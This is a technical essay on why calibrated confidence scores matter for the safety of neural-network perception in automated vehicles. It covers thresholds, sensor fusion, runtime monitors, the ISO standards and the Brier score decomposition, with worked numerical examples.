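# Calibrated confidence and accuracy as safety properties of learned components

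## What a confidence score is, and why accuracy does not assess it

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. In a car, it might take a camera image and output the label "pedestrian" with a confidence score of 0.93. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the output is to be right. Other parts of the car act on it. Sensor fusion weighs the camera's output against the radar's, a runtime monitor watches the component in operation and can reject its output, and fallback logic slows the car or hands over control after a rejection. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why the score matters with a car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network cannot confidently tell whether an obstruction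 is there.

Relying on a confidence score only works if the score is correct in some checkable sense. Developers usually compare networks by accuracy and, for object detectors, mean average precision, but neither measures whether the confidence scores are correct.

### What the component outputs

A classifier picks one class from a fixed list. Its last layer computes an unbounded number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class k, softmax divides exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z_k is the logit for class k. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and background become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier picks the class with the largest softmax value, and engineers usually use that value as the confidence score.

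This arithmetic does not make 0.936 the probability of being right. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainties we can rely on*, an introduction for lay readers, describes a network trained only on dogs and domestic cats. Shown a jaguar, the network will probably output "domestic cat" with very high confidence, because a jaguar looks more like a cat than a dog and the network has no third option. Training can also inflate the scores on familiar classes. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the score on the true class. Guo and colleagues point out that a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can lower this loss further by raising its confidence.

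An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021), the score expresses certainty that an object of that category is present at that location, so one number covers both category and location. Some networks also estimate how far off a measured quantity may be. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues describe networks that predict a mean and a variance, so that an estimated distance to a pedestrian comes with an expected spread of error.

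### What accuracy and average precision count

Accuracy is the share of predicted labels that match the true labels. Once the predicted labels are fixed, their confidence scores do not affect accuracy, so a developer could overwrite every score with 0.99 and the accuracy would stay the same.

Mean average precision uses the confidence scores, so its failure to assess them is less obvious. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes how it is calculated in the COCO detection challenge, a common benchmark. The evaluator first matches each detected box to a real object of the same class if the two overlap enough. A matched box is a true positive and an unmatched one is a false positive. The evaluator then sorts the detections by confidence, highest first, and works down the list, calculating precision (the share of detections so far that are true positives) and recall (the share of real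 objects found so far) at each step. The final score is the mean of the precision values over recall levels, overlap thresholds and classes.

Average precision penalises a high-confidence mistake more than a low-confidence one. *Beyond mAP* (2022) works through a case with ten real objects and ten detections, one of which is false. If the false detection has the highest confidence of the ten, average precision is 0.81. If it has the lowest, average precision is 0.9. But the penalty depends only on the order of the scores. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows two detectors that find the same boxes with different scores and get identical average precision, because the ranking is the same. Dividing every score by ten would also leave average precision unchanged, but a monitor that accepts only detections scoring above 0.5 would then reject all of them.

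The metric also does not help anyone choose that threshold, which *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists among the metric's deficiencies. This is a problem even when the threshold serves no safety purpose. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) gives the example of a demonstration that displays all detections scoring above 0.5. The display is consistent across categories only if 0.5 means the same thing for a bus as for a bicycle.

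### Calibration

The property that accuracy and average precision leave untested is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. The standard illustration comes from weather forecasting. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, writes Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, then it should rain on roughly 70% of them. For a classifier the condition is

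P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a component is calibrated, 80% of its outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct. A component is overconfident when the observed share of correct outputs is lower than the score. A component that outputs a variance is overconfident when its errors are more spread out than that variance indicates.

The words "for every p" matter because confidence can match accuracy on average without matching it at each score. The Fraunhofer introduction uses a looser definition, under which a model is well calibrated when its average confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a network gives half its outputs a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and is right 70% of the time in both halves. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so it meets the looser definition. But a monitor that accepts the outputs scored 0.9 will let through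 three times as many errors as that score implies.

The probability is defined over a population of inputs. On a single frame the network is either right or wrong, so one case cannot show that a score of 0.8 is false. Calibration is therefore a property of a component together with the conditions in which it was measured. A detector can be calibrated on dry roads in daylight but miscalibrated in snow.

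Nobody can compute the probability exactly from a finite test set, since the score varies continuously and few outputs share the same value. Evaluators therefore group outputs with similar scores into bins and draw a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows confidence, divided into, say, ten equal intervals, and the height of the bar over each interval is the share of outputs in that interval that were right. For a calibrated component, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many outputs lie behind each bar, so authors often pair it with a histogram of the scores, as *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

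A more accurate network can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a 5-layer network of an older design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. A team choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse-calibrated network. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Together, the two results suggest that an engineer can infer very little about a network's calibration from its high accuracy.

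### Errors without faults

The car industry divides safety between two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This division is why a safety engineer should plan for a network that is confidently wrong instead of demanding one without defects.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018). The malfunction may be a random hardware failure, such as a memory cell that breaks, or a systematic failure, such as a programming error present in every car of the series. Engineers assess each hazard and assign it an integrity level from A to D, with D the most stringent, and the level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. The standard relies on the concept of a fault, which ISO defines as an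 "abnormal condition" that can cause an element to fail.

A network can miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when the processor multiplies correctly, the weights are the ones that training produced, and the code follows its design. The network is not good enough on that image. Such cases fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in the performance of the parts. It excludes faults that ISO 26262 already covers. According to its introduction, these concerns apply in particular to systems that use machine learning. One example in the standard is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

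Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) apply the standard's causal chain to a network in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. In their example, the triggering condition is a stop sign of a design that was not in the training data. The sign activates an insufficiency in the network, which fails to recognise it, and the car may drive on when it should stop. If the network instead confuses the sign with a different one that also requires a stop, no hazard follows. Either mistake counts as one error in the accuracy score. Ordinary training also gives every example the same weight, whereas safety engineering weights how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are.

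The boundary between the two standards is not entirely clear. ISO (2022) acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures, since ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe. Some hazards fall partly under each standard, such as the cracked lens in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that lets moisture condense behind it. A later specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both the output insufficiencies of AI elements and their systematic and hardware errors. More troubling, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds ISO 21448 vague on how to turn a risk target for the whole vehicle into performance requirements that can be verified on a component. Engineers have to decide at the component level whether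 to require accuracy, calibration or something else.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) separates guarantees that bound the rate of wrong outputs from guarantees about prediction certainty. Burton's example of the second kind is the calibration condition that, of all objects detected with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct detections.

### Two components with the same accuracy

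A hypothetical example shows why confidence is assessed separately from accuracy. Two pedestrian detectors, A and B, each get 951 of 1,000 test frames right, but their confidence scores differ.

| Component | Confidence score | Frames | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| A | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 0.99 | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

A is perfectly calibrated on these frames, since it is right on 891 of the 900 frames it scores at 0.99 and on 60 of the 100 it scores at 0.6. B is overconfident, because a score of 0.99 on 1,000 frames implies about 10 errors and B makes 49.

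A fallback could slow the car whenever a component's confidence drops below 0.9. With A, the fallback would trigger on 100 frames and catch 40 of the 49 errors, letting 9 through. With B, it would never trigger, so all 49 would get through. Both components are 95.1% accurate, but more than five times as many errors would reach the rest of the car with B. The drawback of A is that the car would also slow on 60 frames where the component was right.

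*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, by Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, defines a metric for each side of this trade-off. The remaining error rate is the share of all outputs that are above the threshold and wrong, which is 0.9% for A and 4.9% for B. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that are above the threshold and right, which is 89.1% for A and 95.1% for B. An engineer needs both figures, because a component that always reported low confidence would let no errors through but would keep the car in fallback permanently. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a suitable threshold could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, if a remaining accuracy rate of 75% was acceptable.

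The same benchmark includes two networks similar to A and B. A simple 6-layer network and the deeper VGG16 differed only slightly in accuracy, but on CIFAR-10, VGG16's softmax scores were significantly worse calibrated, and thresholding them did much less to reduce the remaining error. CIFAR-10's small pictures of subjects such as trucks and dogs are very different from road scenes, but the result shows that a gap like the one between A and B can occur in real networks.

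This suggests that downstream safety logic relies on confidence rather than accuracy, so confidence needs its own requirement and test. That thesis is hard to establish. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* observes that researchers often cite safety as the reason for estimating uncertainty in object detection but seldom work out exactly how the two are connected.

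Calibrating B does not necessarily make it safer. Suppose B reports 0.951 on every frame instead of 0.99. It is right on 951 of 1,000 frames, so it is now exactly calibrated, but the fallback still never triggers and the same 49 errors get through. Raising the threshold to 0.96 does not help, because the fallback then triggers on every frame. Pavlovic gives a smaller example, in which a model sees ten pictures, seven of them cats, and has no calibration error because it always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. The recalibrated B lacks discrimination, the ability of the scores to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A had both calibration and discrimination, so calibration alone does not explain why the fallback caught 40 errors with A.

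## How fusion, monitors and fallbacks use confidence scores

In the example of detectors A and B, the fallback used a single threshold of 0.9 to decide whether to slow the car. In a real car, the same score feeds several decisions. Perception components describe the scene, prediction components estimate where other road users will go, and decision components choose the steering and braking. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argued early on that each component should accept the previous component's uncertainty as input and pass its own to the next.

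In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of an automated car. The perception component detects the oncoming car but misses the turning lane and the flashing indicator. If it passes on only its best guess, the prediction component receives no evidence of a turn, and the automated car drives on. If it passes on probabilities, its best guess is still just as wrong, but the prediction component can calculate how likely the oncoming car is to block the road, and the decision component can slow the automated car down.

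The example is hypothetical, and it works only if the perception component gives the turn a realistic probability. A score of 0.001 for "turning" would not help if 20% of such cars turn. McAllister and colleagues therefore wanted calibration plots for the intermediate components in particular. The final steering or braking command is a hard decision, so it has no uncertainty to test.

### Thresholds

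A threshold turns a probability into an action, and the right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose a detector proposes a box that contains a real object with probability p. The car can keep the box or discard it. Let a false alarm cost one unit and a miss cost λ units. Keeping the box costs 1 − p on average, because that is the chance of a false alarm. Discarding it costs λp. The car should therefore keep the box when

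1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss is as bad as one false alarm, and 0.01 if a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. At 0.01, the car should react even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is there.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies this rule to a camera detector in bad weather. It also calculates the λ implied by picking the threshold with the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), a common choice. For this detector, that λ is about 1.8, so a developer who chose the threshold this way would be treating a missed pedestrian as less serious than two unnecessary slowdowns.

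The rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if p is a true probability. Let q be the share of real objects among all boxes with score p. The average loss is 1 − q for keeping one of these boxes and λq for discarding it, so the boxes should be kept when q ≥ 1/(1 + λ). Using p instead of q gives the same decision only when both are on the same side of this threshold.

For example, take λ = 99 and 1,000 boxes that all have a score of 0.005. The rule discards them. If the scores are right, five boxes contain real objects, and discarding all the boxes gives a loss of 5 × 99 = 495 units, compared with 995 for keeping them. If 30 boxes contain real objects, discarding gives a loss of 2,970 units, about three times the 970 for keeping. The difference between 0.005 and 0.03 would be hard to notice in a reliability diagram with ten equal intervals, because both values fall in the first interval. But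 when misses are much worse than false alarms, the threshold lies in this range.

A miscalibrated score does not harm a decision if p and q are on the same side of its threshold. However, emergency braking, a gentle slowdown and a warning to the driver have different cost ratios, so they need different thresholds on the same score. The score is sure to work for all of them only if it equals q everywhere, which is the definition of calibration. For one fixed cost ratio, an engineer could instead use labelled data to find the threshold with the lowest cost, which only requires the score to rank cases well.

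Taylor and colleagues show how the rule fails in practice. They trained a model to convert the detector's outputs into probabilities, using 21,831 frames from BDD100K, a large set of driving images. On held-out BDD100K images, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was only 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the model on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, sand and snow. With λ = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, but in fog 17% of the boxes scored near that threshold were real, so the model understated their probability. Discarding a box just below the threshold therefore gives an average loss of 1.7 units, about twice the 0.83 units from keeping it.

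The alternative is to fix the share of objects that the detector may miss and accept whatever false alarms result. Taylor and colleagues set this share at 20% and fitted a separate threshold for each condition. This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image on DAWN. On BDD100K images taken at night, it produced between 43 and 117, which would make a fallback useless. No threshold can recover the 11–18% of objects for which the detector produced no usable box, because those objects have no score.

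### Fusing class probabilities

Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera are pointed at the same spot, and each has its own detector. Let y stand for "a pedestrian is there", and let x₁ and x₂ be the two images. Sensor fusion needs P(y | x₁, x₂), but the detectors supply only P(y | x₁) and P(y | x₂) separately.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive the combination from Bayes' rule, which makes P(y | x₁, x₂) proportional to P(x₁, x₂ | y) P(y). They assume that the images are conditionally independent. This means that once it is known whether a pedestrian is there, one image gives no further information about the other. The first factor then splits into P(x₁ | y) P(x₂ | y). Applying Bayes' rule again to each part gives

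P(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(y | x₁) P(y | x₂) / P(y).

The result is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that a pedestrian is there divided by the probability that none is. The fused odds are the product of the two detectors' odds, divided by the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at an image. If the prior odds are even, the division has no effect. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

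log-odds(fused) = log-odds(camera 1) + log-odds(camera 2).

If both detectors report 0.9, each score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying them gives fused odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. This higher confidence is justified if both scores are right.

Now suppose both detectors are overconfident, and a pedestrian is there in only 70% of the cases where one of them reports 0.9. The real odds that a pedestrian is there are 7 to 3 when one detector reports 0.9 and 49 to 9 when both do, which is a probability of 0.845. The car acts on a stated risk of 1.2% when the real risk is 15.5%, nearly 13 times as high. Each detector alone understates its risk by only a factor of three. A third detector with the same fault would raise the factor to 53, because every sensor adds its error to the sum of log-odds. Adding sensors still lowers the real risk, but the stated risk falls much faster.

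Correlated errors can cause a similar failure even when each detector is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the spots have a pedestrian, and each detector fires on 90% of those spots and on 10% of the empty ones. A detection from either one is then correct 90% of the time. If the detectors' false alarms are independent, both fire on 1% of the empty spots. But the same object can cause a false alarm in both. Chen and colleagues show a street scene in which both the ordinary and the thermal detector mistook statues for pedestrians. If such objects make both detectors fire on 5% of the empty spots, and their correct detections remain independent, the real odds after two detections are 81 to 5. That is a 5.8% risk of error, almost five times the stated 1.2%. If the second detector merely copies the first, the real probability stays at 0.9, but the formula still gives 0.988. Testing the calibration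 of each component separately would not reveal this, so the fused probability needs its own test.

Averaging the scores or taking the higher one avoids the independence formula used in Bayesian fusion, but both methods have problems. Averaging scores of 0.80 and 0.70 gives 0.75, so a pedestrian that both cameras see would rank below one that a single camera sees with a score of 0.85. Bayesian fusion would give the first pedestrian 0.90. Taking the higher score works badly when the detectors disagree. With scores of 0.95 and 0.05 it gives 0.95, whereas Bayesian fusion, which sums the log-odds, gives 0.5.

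Chen and colleagues compared the methods on KAIST, a benchmark of paired ordinary and thermal street images. They measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several false-alarm rates. This was about 19% with either camera alone, 19.5% with averaged scores, 10.8% with the higher of the two scores, and 8.6% with Bayesian fusion. Adding a third network reduced the misses further, even though it already used both images and was therefore far from independent of the other two.

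These results are good evidence that Bayesian fusion helps find pedestrians, but weak evidence that the fused probabilities are right, because the benchmark depends only on how the method ranks its detections. The results do show that the detectors' scores must at least be comparable with each other. Recalibrating the two detectors that Chen and colleagues trained themselves made little difference, probably because both had the same architecture and training loss. When they added a detector from another research group, calibration became "crucial", and they had to rescale and shift its log-odds before the sum worked well. A car maker that buys components from several suppliers is in a similar position.

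Engineers can reduce the double counting by learning a weight for each detector's log-odds, so that detectors whose errors coincide count for less. This requires labelled data from all the sensors at once, and in these experiments it performed about as well as the plain sum. When sensors report positions instead of classes, fusion weights each estimate by the inverse of its stated variance, so an understated variance gives a sensor too much influence.

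### Replacing uncertain values with safe ones

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four designs for how a monitor responds when a component is too uncertain, and tests them on a truck that follows another truck closely. The follower needs a gap equal to its own stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, which depends on how well the leader's tyres grip the road (the friction coefficient). At 70 km/h, a leader with a coefficient of 0.8 needs about 24 metres to stop, and one with a coefficient of 1.1 needs about 17.5 metres. Underestimating the leader's grip is therefore the dangerous mistake, because the follower then stays too close.

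Without a learned component, an engineer would always assume the highest possible grip, 1.1, and accept a long gap. A learned component can estimate the actual grip, and the four designs differ in how they handle its uncertainty:

- An **uncertainty supervisor** receives one estimate and the probability that it is too low. If that probability exceeds a fixed limit, the supervisor replaces the estimate with 1.1.
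- A **safety margin selector** receives a whole probability distribution. It picks the lowest friction value whose probability of being too low is within the limit.
- An **adaptive** version of each design changes the limit with the situation. In the simulation, the limit was one in 100,000 while a driver supervised the truck and one in a million otherwise.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) applies the same designs to aircraft and treats them as variations of one pattern, which it calls value overriding.

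| How the follower handles the leader's grip | Average gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Estimate with one fixed uncertainty | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

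The best design shortened the gap by 29% for a truck that reacts within a tenth of a second, and by 13% for one with a reaction time closer to a human's. The largest single reduction, about 2 metres, came from passing on the full distribution instead of a single value. Adapting the limit helped less and carries a regulatory risk because, as Groß and colleagues point out, ISO 26262 does not allow engineers to divide driving situations so finely that a safety goal's integrity level drops inappropriately.

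In this simulation the component knew the exact distribution of its own errors. The distances therefore show the benefit of correct uncertainties, but not what happens when the uncertainties are wrong. A short calculation suggests that the designs are very sensitive to wrong uncertainties. For a normal distribution, a limit of one in a million puts the selected friction value 4.75 standard deviations above the estimate. If the real standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, the leader's grip exceeds the selected value about 760 times in a million.

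Only overconfidence reduces safety, because an underconfident component makes the truck keep a longer gap than necessary, which just takes up road space. Groß and colleagues therefore define certainty as a lower bound on the probability of being correct, justified at a chosen level of statistical confidence. An uncertainty wrapper, which adds an uncertainty estimate to an existing model from outside, can provide such a bound. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* presents wrappers as one way to meet the requirements of a January 2024 German specification on uncertainty in machine learning.

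A component can report its uncertainty accurately and still be of no use. If the estimated coefficient is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, adding the margin for a one-in-a-million limit gives a value above the physical maximum of 1.1, so the follower has to assume the worst case anyway.

The designs become harder to apply when several inputs are uncertain. An engineer can divide the acceptable uncertainty among the inputs, but the monitor will then override some inputs unnecessarily while others use less than their share. Combining all the uncertainties and checking only the final gap avoids this, but requires knowing how the errors depend on each other. Groß and colleagues leave the question of dependence open, both between components and between successive moments. For example, a patch of road that causes a wrong friction estimate in one frame will probably cause another in the next.

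### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A monitor does not have to rely on the network's own score. *Introspective Perception* (2016) argued for vision systems that predict their own failures, and used these predictions in robot navigation. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) go beyond perception failures and use the most recent camera images to estimate the probability that the whole system will be safe a given number of frames later. They tested their monitor on a simulated racing car that should stay on the track, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that should stay in its lane.

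One version of the monitor predicts safety directly from the images. Another first forecasts how the scene will develop, then classifies the forecast scene as safe or unsafe. Either version can output a yes-or-no answer or a probability. The yes-or-no answers became unreliable for predictions far ahead. For the racing car, a simple direct network wrongly predicted safety in 27% of the unsafe cases at 60 frames ahead and in 54% at 180 frames.

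Probabilities were easier to get right on average. At 180 frames, recalibration on held-out data reduced the average gap between the same network's predicted and observed safety from 0.139 to 0.009. On the physical car, which was harder, recalibration reduced the gap from 0.280 to 0.075 at 90 frames. Mao and colleagues conclude that predicting a probability suits such uncertain systems better than predicting a verdict. A fallback can then apply the cost rule directly, using the probability of leaving the track as p.

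How strict that fallback can be depends on the remaining calibration error. Mao and colleagues calculated bounds meant to contain this error 95% of the time, and for the racing car they contained it 96% of the time. But the average bound was 0.092 in either direction, so a predicted safety of 0.99 could really be 0.90, which is a 10% chance of leaving the track instead of 1%. The bounds apply to the average over a group of similar predictions, so they do not guarantee the accuracy of any single prediction.

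The monitor can also fail because the images it forecasts look slightly different from real ones, and the part that judges them was trained on real images. That part labeled 0.4% of unsafe scenes as safe on normal racing images, but 53% on strongly distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the network at run time so that it gave consistent, confident answers to several altered copies of each image. However, the adjustment explicitly rewards confidence, and the test did not measure whether the adjusted scores were calibrated.

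The method also needs many examples of failure, which are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on a road. Even the small physical car required more than 10,000 labelled images. The danger must also be visible in camera images, so the method cannot detect stress inside an aircraft's structure.

### Confidence in a label and safety of an action

*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by Or (2026), who heads the company STATE16, covers methods for deciding at run time whether a machine may carry out a proposed action. It objects to treating confidence as evidence of safety at all, because a confidence score describes the model's internal computation, while safety depends on the action, the surroundings and the rules that apply there. For example, a detector can be right about every object in view while the car drives too fast to stop.

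The review illustrates this with a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.45 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear space. If a pallet blocks part of the view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the robot must not proceed, no matter how high its planner's confidence in the route is.

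The objection is correct about what confidence can prove. The cost rule already reflects this, since the action depends on both p, which describes the world, and λ, which describes the consequences. McAllister and colleagues made a related point when they asked whether improving one component's score makes the whole vehicle drive better.

But the robot's safety check depends on calibrated uncertainty. It subtracts an allowance for error from the measured clearance and compares the result with the stopping distance. Suppose the measured clearance is 1.1 metres. With a stated error of 0.1 metres, the robot has 1.0 metre and may proceed. If the error is really 0.3 metres, it has only 0.8 metres and should have stopped. The formula for the stopping distance is the same in both cases, so only the understated error changes the decision. Uncertainty is among the evidence that Or says a runtime check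 should use. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) also feeds perception uncertainty into planning, to prevent task-level failures. Calibration is therefore necessary for a sound safety check but cannot replace it.

This reply answers only part of the objection. If the robot's map is out of date, an error allowance that engineers measured on fresh maps no longer applies, so the system must check the age of its inputs separately. A restricted zone stays restricted even when the robot is certain the zone is empty. A low score can show that a fallback is needed, but not whether the robot should stop, slow down or call for help.

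## Calibration and discrimination as two parts of forecast quality

Detector B has two separate faults. Its score of 0.99 is too high, and the score never varies, so it cannot show which frames are risky. Weather forecasters have long dealt with both faults in forecasts of rain. They score each forecast once they know whether it rained, then split the average score into parts, one of which measures calibration and another discrimination.

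### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − y)² over all forecasts. The log score is the average over all forecasts of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is also the usual training loss of a classifier. Lower values of both scores indicate better forecasts.

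Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. For the Brier score, suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so on average it is

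q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster can reach the minimum only by reporting honestly. The same is true of the log score, where a dishonest report adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. If an event has probability 0.8, an honest report of 0.8 gives an average absolute error |p − y| of 0.32, but a report of 1 gives 0.2. Tuning a network's scores on this measure would therefore make the network overconfident. Accuracy has a milder form of this problem. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes the misclassification error as proper but not strictly proper, because for a yes-or-no event it depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability is on. Honest reports do not lower expected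 accuracy, but reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. The derivation reuses the equation above. Sort N outputs into groups that share the same score. Group k contains n_k outputs with score p_k, and the event happens in a share q_k of them. Within the group, the average Brier score is (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k), so over all groups

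Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − q_k)² + Σ (n_k/N) q_k(1 − q_k).

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, credits this two-part version to Sanders (1963). The second sum is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. By the law of total variance, it equals the variance of all the outcomes together minus the variance of the group frequencies. Writing q̄ for the base rate, the share of all N cases in which the event happens, gives Murphy's version:

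Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − q_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(q_k − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

**Reliability** is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. It is 0 for a calibrated component. The name is confusing because a large value means an unreliable score. Some later work calls the term miscalibration instead.

**Resolution** is the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate, and a larger value improves the Brier score. It is 0 if the event is equally common in every group, since the confidence score then carries no information about the outcome. Resolution depends only on how the confidence score groups the cases, so swapping the labels 0.99 and 0.6 on detector A's two groups would leave resolution unchanged but make reliability much worse.

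**Uncertainty** is the variance of the outcomes themselves. It is also the Brier score of a forecaster who reports the base rate every time.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an equivalent method that needs no sums over groups. It uses the Brier scores of the issued forecasts, a recalibrated version that replaces each forecast value with its observed event frequency, and the constant base rate. Reliability is the Brier score of the issued forecasts minus that of the recalibrated forecasts. Resolution is the Brier score of the base rate minus that of the recalibrated forecasts.

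Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score has such a decomposition. For the log score, Shannon entropy replaces the variance in the uncertainty term, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the squared distances in the other two terms.

Siegert notes that when evaluators group similar scores from real data into bins, Murphy's terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Very narrow bins cause a worse problem, because if each bin holds one output, every q_k is 0 or 1, and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration even for a perfectly calibrated component.

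### The numbers for A and B

For the two detectors, the event in the decomposition is "the output is correct." Both are right on 951 of 1,000 frames, so the uncertainty term is 0.951 × 0.049 = 0.0466 for each.

A's scores match the observed frequencies in both of its groups, so its reliability is 0. Its resolution is

0.9 × (0.99 − 0.951)² + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.951)² = 0.0137.

About 90% of that comes from the 100 frames with a score of 0.6. B has only one group, so its resolution is 0, and its reliability is (0.99 − 0.951)² = 0.0015.

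| Component | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0466 | 0.0329 | 0.118 |
| B | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.0466 | 0.0481 | 0.235 |
| B restated at 0.951 | 0 | 0 | 0.0466 | 0.0466 | 0.196 |

B's Brier score is 0.0152 worse than A's, and overconfidence accounts for only a tenth of the gap. The rest comes from B's lack of resolution, which is why restating B's confidence as 0.951 did not help the fallback. The log score also ranks A above B, but overconfidence accounts for about a third of that gap, because each of B's 49 errors at 0.99 confidence incurs a penalty of 4.6 units.

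Accuracy determines the base rate and therefore the uncertainty term, but not reliability or resolution, so a test report that gives only "95.1% accurate" could describe any row of the table.

The Brier score cannot replace accuracy either. A detector that was right on 49 of 1,000 frames and reported a confidence of 0.049 each time would also score 0.0466, the same as the restated B, because it would be just as predictable. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If the event is "the output is correct", two components with different accuracy do not meet that condition, even if they saw the same images. An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring forecasts of an event in the world, such as "a pedestrian is there".

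### Sharpness subject to calibration

The restated B suggests an objection to treating calibration as a safety property, since a component can be calibrated just by reporting its base rate on every frame. The objection is stronger in forecasting games, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that randomised strategies can achieve calibration in this setting without any knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes. *Calibeating* (2022) concludes that forecasters should be tested on their Brier score, because they can always make their calibration error arbitrarily small.

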